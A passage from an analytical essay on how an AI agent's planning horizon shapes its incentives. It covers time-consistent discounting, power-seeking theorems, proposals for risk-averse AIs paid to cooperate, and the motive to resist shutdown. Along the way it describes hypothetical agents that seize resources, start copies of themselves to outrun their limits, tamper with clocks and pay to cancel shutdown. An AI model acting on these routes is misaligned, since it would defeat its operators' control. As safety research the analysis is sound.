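A rolling horizon can avoid end effects, because the agent never reaches the end of its window. With a 10-step window, which covers the present step and the next nine, skipping upkeep on the machine would always save 3 units and lose 9, so the agent maintains the machine forever. It always plans to skip upkeep in the last three steps of the window, but it carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one. With a 3-step window, upkeep protects only 2 units, so the agent neglects the machine from the start.

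Engineers often control machinery with a rolling window, a method called *receding-horizon control* or *model predictive control*. This method also benefits from a terminal value, which estimates the value of what follows each plan. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2018) shows that, for one standard class of problems, the method works efficiently if that estimate is good.

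A rolling window may cause the agent to keep changing its plan. Suppose it can take a payoff of 1 at step 5 or a payoff of 10 at step 11, but not both, and it knows this from the start. At step 0 the window covers steps 0 to 9, so the larger payoff has no weight yet and the agent plans to take the 1. At step 2 the window reaches step 11, and the agent switches to the 10 even though it has learned nothing new.

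This switch turns out well. However, if the agent foresaw the switch at step 0 and could prevent it, it would give up almost 1 unit to do so, because under its step-0 objective the switch loses 1 unit and gains nothing. An agent with a rolling horizon can thus have a reason to restrict its future choices, even when this makes things worse later.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that never stops changing its plan. It has a 2-step window and can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, where the reward is larger, but then it postpones again, so it never earns anything. The infinitely patient agents in the waiting problem failed in a similar way, but this agent cares about only two steps.

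An agent with a rolling horizon can also keep postponing anything it is supposed to do at the end. Suppose it should hand its work over to a person at the end of its 10-step window, and it earns a reward for every step before the handover. The best plan always puts the handover nine steps from now, so the agent never hands over its work.

An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around this. Lattimore and Hutter treat its choices at different steps as the moves of different players in a game, and look for a policy that no player would want to abandon when its turn comes. The 2-step example has two such policies, one that collects at any odd step and one that collects at any even step. An agent that is due to collect now has no reason to wait, because under the same policy it would also wait at the next step, and the following chance to collect lies outside the window. Since the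 agent moves first, it can choose the policy that collects 2/3 at step 2 over the one that collects 1/2 at step 1. In other problems it may be unclear which policy the agent would settle on, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as a reason to avoid such objectives.

They also note that the problem seems rare in game-playing programs, many of which search a fixed number of moves ahead. Presumably few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player puts off taking it.

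### How far a discounted agent looks ahead

Under a discount factor γ, all steps together have a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the steps from $n$ onwards have a weight of $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. The share that lies beyond the first $n$ steps is therefore $\gamma^n$. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share ε of the weight:

$$n = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}$$

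rounded up to a whole step.

| γ | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

The length of a discounting agent's horizon depends as much on the share of the total weight it has to cover as on γ. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives an agent with γ = 0.95 a planning range of about 10 to 20 steps, which is consistent with the 14 steps needed to cover half the weight. Covering 99% of the weight takes the same agent 90 steps.

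A large enough effect beyond the effective horizon still changes what the agent does. At γ = 0.9, the agent will accept a loss of 5 now to prevent a loss of 50 that is up to 21 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 up to 229 steps away. If the later loss is 50 million, the agent with γ = 0.9 will accept a loss of 5 now to prevent it 150 steps ahead, far beyond the 44 steps in the table.

A discounted agent has no final steps in which to neglect the machine. Skipping upkeep reduces its later rewards by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 3 if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. So it either maintains the machine at every step or never does. But discounting changes the plan at every date, whereas a distant fixed end changes it only near the end. In Cai and Nitta's model economy, a planner with no discount or final date invests 30% of output, and a discount factor of 0.9 lowers that share to 27% in every period.

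### Which weights keep a plan stable

An objective is *time-consistent* if the mere passage of time never gives the agent a reason to change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weights have this property. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives to step $t$ when it is at step $k$. The objective is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

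$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

For an agent's choices to stay consistent, the weights of any two future steps must stay in the same proportion as time passes. If the proportion changed, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, with the amounts set so that the agent would later change its mind.

A fixed end passes this test because each step up to $T$ has a weight of 1 and each later step a weight of 0, whichever step the agent has reached. The rolling window fails it because, in the example with two payoffs, the weight of step 11 rose from 0 to 1 while the weight of step 5 stayed at 1.

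The weight of a step often depends only on how far away it is. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that the only time-consistent weighting of this kind is the geometric one, $\gamma^{t-k}$. For example, steps 8 and 9 are one and two steps away when the agent is at step 7, and zero and one step away when it is at step 8. The ratio of their weights stays the same only if the second step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor as the first. The same reasoning applies to every further step.

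Psychologists and economists often describe human impatience with *hyperbolic* weights, $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, where κ sets how quickly they fall. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that at κ = 1 the first step of delay halves the weight of a reward, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only an eleventh. An agent with these weights that can have 1 dollar on day 365 or 1.10 dollars on day 366 plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the dollar when day 365 arrives.

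The agent changes its plan because it measures delay afresh from each new day. If it kept the weights it assigned on day 0, it would stick to its plan, but its policy would have to depend on the step number as well as the state. Moghimi and colleagues criticize a 2019 system by Fedus and colleagues for combining hyperbolic discounting with a policy that ignored the step number. Their version uses the step number, and it learned faster in a simple environment and performed better on Atari video games.

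Hyperbolic weights can make an agent more or less patient than geometric ones. Moghimi and colleagues compared hyperbolic weights (κ = 1) with geometric weights (γ = 0.8) in a small grid world. Under the hyperbolic weights, an agent that maximized its expected reward went to a nearer target, because these weights fall faster at first. A risk-averse agent went to a safer, more distant target, because they fall more slowly later.

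Weights can also depend on the agent's age. If steps count from 1 and step $t$ always has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, the plan is stable, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, half lies in the next 1,000. A test in the first hundred steps would therefore show little about how far ahead the agent will plan later. If the same formula used delay instead of age, the agent's plans would be inconsistent over time.

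| Weighting | Weight of step $t$, seen from step $k$ | Steps that hold half the weight | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | 1 up to $T$, then 0 | Half of those left | Yes |
| Rolling window of $H$ steps | 1 for $H$ steps, then 0 | $H/2$ | No |
| Geometric | $\gamma^{t-k}$ | Constant | Yes |
| Power, by age | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $k$, so it grows with age | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | None, as the total weight is infinite | No |

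Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that changes its plans loses at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, as is a rolling window that cuts off a geometric sum far enough ahead.

### Hutter's search for a natural horizon

Even with a time-consistent objective, the designer still has to choose $T$ or γ. Marcus Hutter faced this choice with AIXI, his mathematical model of an agent that could learn to act well in any computable world. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but Hutter intended it as a definition of intelligence, and he wanted that definition to have no adjustable settings.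 In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he calls the horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness" and goes through the options for setting it.

An agent's lifetime is the right horizon to use if it is fixed and the designer knows it in advance. Often nobody knows it, because people decide how long to run an agent by watching how well it works.

Geometric discounting doesn't require a known lifetime, but it introduces a time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is just as arbitrary. Some tasks will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. A discounted agent may also stop learning too early. If it chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, the best policy for its objective can get stuck on the worse machine forever, because trying the other one lowers its expected reward now, while the benefit of knowing more comes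 later and is discounted.

A horizon that grows with the agent's age avoids a fixed time scale. Hutter finds this appealing partly because people of age $k$ seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. But the designer must still choose what multiple of its age the agent looks ahead, and Hutter was uneasy about building in any such limit. He preferred to give step $k$ the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. Enormous numbers with simple definitions have short programs and so keep substantial weight, which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. However, no program can compute these weights exactly.

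Hutter also defines an infinite version without a discount, in which the agent takes an action that is best for arbitrarily long finite lifetimes. Such an action always exists if the agent has finitely many actions. But this agent puts off its reward forever in the waiting problems. Hutter conjectured, without proof, that the infinite version would behave correctly in worlds where rewards depend less on what the agent did in the remote past.

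That leaves the long-run average, which turns out to be closely related to discounting. Take any stream of bounded rewards, and let $\gamma_i$ now be the weight of step $i$, counting from 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* proves that

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i \;=\; \lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i}{\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i}$$

whenever both limits exist. The left side is the long-run average. The right side is the discounted value of everything from step $k$ onwards, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, as $k$ grows. The result holds for any weights that have a finite sum and never increase. The discount stays the same throughout, so this differs from letting γ approach 1.

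Either limit can fail to exist. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … averages 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted value alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. If the runs instead get longer, with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average is again 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become longer than the effective horizon. The weights $1/(i(i+1))$ give a limit of 1/2 here, since their horizon grows fast enough to include more and more runs. Hutter shows that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted limit exists whenever the average does.

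The theorem doesn't make the choice of discount unimportant, because agents with different discounts may choose policies that lead to different streams.

### Steps, tokens and calendar time

All these horizons are measured in steps, and a step isn't a fixed amount of time. As Boutilier and colleagues note, steps and units of time are the same only if the agent acts at every step and every action takes one unit. The agent with γ = 0.99 will accept a loss of 5 now to prevent a loss of 50 up to 229 steps ahead. If it takes one step a minute, it protects against such losses in the next 3 hours and 49 minutes. If new hardware lets it take one step a second, that shrinks to 3 minutes and 49 seconds, although nobody has edited its objective.

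The designer can tie the weights to calendar time instead. A factor of 0.99 per minute becomes about 0.99983 per second, so the faster agent's horizon covers the same length of time as before. But the agent can take sixty times as many steps in that time, so projects that used to take too many steps to produce a reward within the horizon may now be worthwhile.

The designer of a language model might measure its horizon in tokens, so that thinking uses up the horizon but waiting doesn't. An agent with 1,000 tokens left could then start a program that runs for a month and still have most of its horizon left when the program finishes. It might also hand work to another model whose tokens don't count. Measuring the horizon in computing time leaves similar gaps, and the same amount of time allows more computation whenever the developer buys faster chips.

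Copies make the choice of clock harder. If ten copies share a limit of 1,000 steps, they reach it after 100 steps each. If each copy counts from zero, an agent at step 999 can start a copy with another 1,000 steps to go, and it has a reason to do so if its objective includes what the copy achieves. A calendar date ends the objective for every copy at once, and people can easily check it. It also allows the most work before the end, since a hundred copies that each work at sixty times the original speed can do more than 16 years of the original agent's work in a day.

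## How the horizon changes the value of gathering resources

The depot agent from the opening example can either earn 1 unit per step, or earn nothing for ten steps while it expands and then earn 2 units per step. Suppose for now that nobody will switch it off.

If the objective counts $N$ steps, the agent earns $N$ units without expanding and $2(N-10)$ with it, so expansion pays only if the objective counts more than 20 steps. Under a discounted objective, the two totals are

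$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

and expansion pays only if $\gamma^{10}$ is above 1/2, which means a γ above about 0.933. Under the long-run average, the steps without income don't matter, and the agent expands however long the work takes.

Both thresholds arise because expansion removes the reward from the first ten steps and doubles it at every later step. Expansion is therefore the better choice if more than half of the objective's weight lies after the first ten steps.

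### Growth rate against discount rate

More generally, suppose a project takes $m$ steps without income and then multiplies the agent's reward by $k$. It pays if more than $1/k$ of the weight lies after the first $m$ steps. For a discounted objective, this means $\gamma^m > 1/k$, or

$$\frac{\ln k}{m} > -\ln \gamma$$

The agent expands if its income grows faster on average over the project than its discount rate per step. Income that doubles in ten steps grows at 6.9% per step, so the agent expands at γ = 0.95, where the discount rate is 5.1%, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is 10.5%.

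An objective with a fixed end behaves differently when the gain is very large. The table gives the longest project, in steps, that is still worthwhile:

| Objective | Doubles income | Multiplies it by 10 | Multiplies it by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, no discount | 9 | 17 | 19 |
| 100 steps, no discount | 49 | 89 | 99 |
| γ = 0.9, no end | 6 | 21 | 65 |
| γ = 0.99, no end | 68 | 229 | 687 |

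No gain, however large, makes a 20-step objective favour a project that takes 20 steps or more. Discounting has no such limit.

If the agent can expand repeatedly, doubling its income every ten steps, it keeps expanding as long as more than 20 steps remain. With a horizon of 100 steps, it expands eight times and then earns 256 units per step for the last 20 steps, a total of 5,120 units instead of the 100 it would earn without expanding. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it expands 98 times if nothing limits the depot's size.

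An agent with a rolling window of more than 20 steps always has more than 20 steps ahead of it, so it keeps expanding and never earns anything. A discounted agent with γ above 0.933 has no best plan, because one more doubling before it starts earning always raises its total. In practice, growth slows as the depot runs out of customers or space. The agent then stops expanding once the growth rate from a further expansion falls to its discount rate, so a more patient agent ends up with a larger depot.

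### Power as an average over goals

We can calculate what the depot agent will do because we know its objective. Developers may not know what objective their training has produced, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do under most objectives. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

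Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total the agent can achieve from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights of all later steps add up to 1, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have, so a state's power measures how well the agent could do from there across its possible goals.

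Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If it can settle permanently in either of two states, it picks the better one, and its power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The theorems start from any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, so they don't require random rewards. An option is better for "most" reward functions if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. For example, an agent might choose between a room with one place to stay and a room with two, where the three places have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The room with two places is better in four of the six possible orders.

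The proof pairs reward functions. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, with different states in the same arrangement. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies makes going right strictly better. So going right is strictly better for at least as many reward functions as going left is. This result holds at every γ, but Turner and colleagues note that few environments have the exact symmetry it needs.

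The results for γ = 1 apply much more widely. When γ = 1, the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the states, or cycles of states, that it can stay in forever matter. Given two similar sets of these, the agent tends to end up in the larger one. It also tends to avoid any single state that it can't leave, such as being switched off. Because power changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1.

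At lower values of γ, the ranking of states by power can reverse. Imagine two posts that an agent might hold. In post A, it can choose among three temporary jobs that last one step, but all of them lead to the same permanent job. In post B, it must first spend one step in training, and can then choose among three permanent jobs. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{POWER}(A) = \tfrac34(1-\gamma) + \tfrac12\gamma \qquad \text{POWER}(B) = \tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma$$

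Which position is more powerful depends on how far ahead the agent's objective reaches. Post A has more power than post B if γ is below 1/2, and less if γ is above it. If the training takes ten steps, the threshold rises to about 0.835. The result that holds at every γ doesn't apply here because neither post's options include a copy of the other's.

Patience also makes temporary losses less important. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. This limit is 0.5 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent therefore has little reason to hold on to something it can quickly get back, though it may have a strong reason to avoid irreversible losses.

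### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy and can see the full state of a world with finitely many states. Trained agents rarely behave optimally in complicated worlds and usually see only part of the state.

An action that leads to more power can be the worse choice for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

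The definition also assumes that the agent can use every option it has. In another example, one state offers two easily reached destinations. A second state offers three, but two of them can each be reached only by finding one particular action among $10^{10^{10}}$. The second state has more power according to the formula, but an agent that learns by trial and error would in practice be better off in the first.

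Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents gather resources at other people's expense when γ is close to 1, but none of the theorems shows this. They add that they don't yet understand when power seeking would disempower others. They also acknowledge that treating all reassignments as equally likely ignores that developers usually try to choose good rewards.

Thorstad gives this last point much more weight. He describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything else. Most reassignments of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The number of such reassignments matters only if training could easily have produced one of them, which Thorstad doubts for capable agents with reasonable training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have ended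 up with these values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would increase the number of bad reassignments without making him any more dangerous.

He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, we can predict little about what agents will do by counting states. This seems a good objection to treating the count as a probability, since the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. The objection is weaker when the extra options really differ, as the things money can buy do.

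Neither of these objections removes the depot agent's motive to expand, because its own objective rewards output, whatever other reward functions would favour. The same is true of any agent that people instruct to make a profit. For such agents, the more relevant objection is about how much power they would seek. Thorstad points out that an argument predicting catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and most people who want money don't want to rule the world. The horizon directly affects how much an agent seeks, since the depot agent that can keep expanding does so eight times when it has 100 steps and 98 times when it has 1,000.

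The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow defends a weaker form of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for many different goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. However, disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. Tending to keep options open is also different from tending to maximize the chance that they stay open.

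### When power seeking is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the original idea contains some truth that the sceptics have missed. He replaces the reward functions and discount factors with finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of several outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for these outcomes. Its goals are random in the sense that they don't favour any outcome in advance, don't exclude any pattern of preferences, and aren't indifferent between all outcomes.

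An agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it allows everything the other does and something more. If the position also improves on the other in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. So power can be useful for most goals even without an endless future or a discount factor γ close to 1.

Many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, which leaves the others with 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers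 the second, where its expected value is 3/5 rather than 1/2. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

He concludes that the tendency to seek power is most predictable when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because such control is useful for nearly any goal. The tendency is less predictable when an agent has many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things. Even complete control isn't worth seeking if the agent's prospects are already very good or if gaining control would mean risking or giving up too much.

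With a finite horizon, this argument also requires that the agent be able to use its new power before the horizon passes. Otherwise, everything it could do with that power has the same score, so the power is worthless to it.

### Whether a short horizon removes the motive

The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* bases a safety proposal on this idea. It describes an AI that answers questions truthfully, with a utility that drops to zero at a set time and stays there. A deceptive scheme takes time to devise and longer to benefit the AI. If the horizon comes before the benefit, the AI gains nothing by carrying it out. The AI might even tell people about a scheme it had thought of, if it were rewarded for doing so.

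A finite horizon discourages schemes that bring gains only after it ends, but some resources are quick to seize and use. Suppose the depot agent can take over a rival's warehouse in two steps without income, and then earn 11 units per step. With a horizon of three steps, the takeover is already worthwhile, because the agent earns 11 units instead of 3. The larger the gain, the sooner the horizon can come after the takeover and still leave it worthwhile.

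Other ways of gathering resources require the agent to give up almost no reward. If sending a single message lowers the agent's current reward by 0.001 and gets it enough extra computing power to raise its next reward by 0.01, the message is worthwhile for any γ above 0.1. When gathering resources takes nothing from the agent's reward before the horizon and adds to it only afterward, the agent is indifferent between taking the resources and leaving them alone.

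A short horizon can strengthen the motive to gather resources, because costs that arrive late count for little or nothing. An agent gains from borrowing 100 units today and repaying 150 after its horizon if it can turn the loan into reward in time. A discounted agent gains from borrowing at up to about 1% interest per step when γ = 0.99, and up to about 11% when γ = 0.9. Impatient agents therefore have less reason to save but more reason to borrow, and others may bear the consequences of both.

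A one-day horizon is long for a fast agent, since it contains 86,400 steps at one step per second. Builders and delivery lorries would still limit how quickly the depot could grow, but an agent can open accounts, rent computing power or start copies of itself without waiting for them. If it could double its computing power every hour, it could do so 24 times in a day.

The agent might also tamper with the clock. If its objective counts reward until a clock shows noon, slowing the clock gives it more time to collect reward. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests basing the clock on a local physical process that nobody can alter, perhaps radioactive decay.

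Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described an agent with much stricter limits in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). It works in episodes with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. Money or allies outside the room are useless to the agent if it cares only about reward in the current episode, nothing outside can affect that reward before the episode ends, and the agent has learned this. The sealed room matters as much as the short horizon. The depot agent could not work under these conditions, because its income depends on suppliers and customers outside.

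### Limiting resources instead of time

A designer could instead limit how much the agent gains from having more, most simply with a cap. Suppose the depot agent's objective has no end date but stops counting at 100 units. If nothing can go wrong, the agent has no reason to expand, since it will reach 100 either way. But if the depot has a 1% chance of failing permanently after each step, the agent's expected total is about 63 units if it doesn't expand and about 71 if it does. A cap removes the reason to pursue units beyond it, but the agent may still have reason to gather extra resources to make reaching the cap more likely.

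*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from June of that year, recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The proposal's main example uses the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the discounted value of its expected future pay. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows, but never exceeds it.

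The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it vast wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Since utility can't exceed 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5 to it, however much there is to win. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate if

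$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which holds if $x$ is above $100 \ln 51$, or about 393 dollars. An offer of 394 dollars is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half of everything it could win.

The exact degree of risk aversion matters little for preventing rebellion. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer rises to about 3.94 million dollars, or some 1,000 dollars a day, which could still be less than a very capable AI's work is worth. However, too much risk aversion can make small thefts attractive if they are likely to succeed. An AI with a coefficient of 0.1 would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of 394 dollars.

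No payment works if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. The proposal is therefore meant for AIs whose rebellion would still have a fair chance of failing. People could pay these AIs to reveal their misalignment or to do safety research.

The AI would also be extremely averse to losses. In one example, *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. The AI then gives up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI this averse to losses in human welfare might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of disaster, so the proposal advises against giving an AI with this risk aversion the goal of simply maximizing welfare.

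Training also might not produce the right behaviour. Developers can let an AI choose between small gambles for real money, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. They could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000. The proposal cites early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and this carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high stakes.

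Risk aversion does little to stop a safe investment. Suppose each unit of the depot's output is worth a dollar and the agent counts its total wealth after 100 steps. Expanding gives it 180 dollars instead of 100, so even a risk-averse agent would expand. If the expansion had a 30% chance of leaving it with nothing, the risk-averse agent would decline, while an agent that maximized its expected wealth would go ahead. A short horizon, by contrast, removes the motive for slow projects, even safe ones, but not for fast projects, even risky ones.

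| Way of gaining resources | Short horizon | Risk aversion with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe, such as years of investment | Removes the motive if the payoff comes too late | Leaves it |
| Slow and risky | Removes the motive if the payoff comes too late | Removes it if the pay is more certain |
| Fast and risky, such as a sudden attempt at takeover | Leaves it | Removes it if the pay is more certain |
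| Fast and safe, such as an easy theft that nobody will notice | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A designer could use both limits, but a short horizon can require larger payments. An AI that discounts at 1% an hour instead of 10% a year would need a wage of about 95 dollars a day to reach the same 394 dollars of discounted value. If its objective ended tonight, its employers would have to pay the full 394 dollars before then.

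A finite horizon could also remove one reason for a risk-averse AI to rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that cares about how many paperclips the world will ever contain. Even a small purchase today could affect that number unpredictably over the centuries, so cooperating would also be risky, and taking control might reduce the uncertainty. The paper finds that slightly higher pay would outweigh this incentive to rebel. An AI whose objective ended next year would not care about uncertainty after that, so it would not need the extra pay.

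## How the horizon changes the motive to resist shutdown

Suppose the depot's operators have decided to switch off the agent, which earns 1 unit per step, at step 20. The agent can cancel the shutdown at step 0 by giving up some reward. The most it would give up is the total weight of the steps it would otherwise lose. Under a discounted objective, this is

$$\sum_{t=20}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

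or about 82 units at γ = 0.99 and about 1.2 units at γ = 0.9. An agent that counts 100 steps without a discount would give up 80 units. If the objective counts only steps 0 to 19, the agent would give up nothing.

The agent may not get a chance to interfere until later, which changes some of these figures:

| Objective | Most it would pay at step 0 | Most it would pay at step 19 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no end | 82 | 99 |
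| γ = 0.9, no end | 1.2 | 9 |
| 100 steps, no discount | 80 | 80 |
| Rolling window of 20 steps | 0 | 19 |
| 20 steps, no discount | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent has little reason to prepare against a shutdown 20 steps away, but it would give up nine steps' income to stop an imminent one. The agent with a rolling window goes from no motive to a strong one as the shutdown approaches. Impatience therefore discourages long preparations for resistance more than it discourages last-minute resistance.

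The objective that ends after 20 steps removes the agent's motive to resist shutdown only because the operators also chose to switch it off at step 20. If they decide at step 15 to switch it off immediately, the agent would lose 5 units, so it would sacrifice up to 5 units to stop them.

The option to expand the depot can strengthen the agent's motive to cancel the shutdown. If the shutdown goes ahead, expanding gains the agent nothing. If the agent cancels it, at γ = 0.99 it can expand and earn a discounted total of about 181 units, compared with 18 if it runs the depot as it is until step 20. It would therefore give up to 163 units to cancel, twice as much as when it couldn't expand. At γ = 0.9 it wouldn't expand in either case, so the most it would give up is still 1.2 units.

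### Patience and the shutdown button

These figures depend on a particular formula. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that cover a much wider range of agents. He imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. In the simplest case, its choice affects only the probability of a press.

By the theorem for this case, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. It thinks at least one step ahead. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. It wants higher chances of the things it prefers, and it doesn't care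 how probability is divided between things it ranks equally. Finally, it has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Another theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are also *complete*, meaning that the agent lacks a preference between two options only when it values them equally. Even a slight improvement to one option then creates a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, so in at least 30 it has a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

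The remaining theorem is about patience, and it allows tampering to cost something. Take a stream with a reward of $i$ at an earlier step and $j$ at a later one. The agent is patient about these two steps if

$$(i-e,\; j+ke) \;\succ\; (i,\; j) \;\succ\; (i+e,\; j-le)$$

with all other rewards unchanged. It would give up $e$ at the earlier step to gain $ke$ at the later one, and it would turn down an extra $e$ at the earlier step if that lost it $le$ at the later one.

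The next comparison is between $(i, j)$ and $(i, \text{off})$, in which people switch the agent off just before the later step. If the agent prefers to keep running, then by transitivity it also prefers $(i-e, j+ke)$ to $(i, \text{off})$, so it would sacrifice $e$ to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, it also prefers $(i, \text{off})$ to $(i+e, j-le)$, so it would sacrifice $e$ to bring the shutdown about. If it values the two equally, both conclusions follow. Besides transitivity, the proof assumes that preferences are complete and don't depend on which other options are available, and that only the rewards and the time of shutdown matter to the agent.

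A more patient agent accepts smaller values of $k$ and $l$, so it will make a larger sacrifice for the same later gain. But even quite impatient agents make such sacrifices. Thornley suggests that a useful fact-finding agent should at least prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now. If finding no facts in a step is no better or worse than being off, the agent would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would lose it 101 at the next step. A discount factor of 0.5 is enough for this, and few developers would choose one so low. Thornley considers impatience a promising way to control agents, but warns that each increase in patience makes an agent both more useful and more willing to make sacrifices to influence the button. Preventing tampering depends on whether people can make it require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

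### What a shutdown request changes

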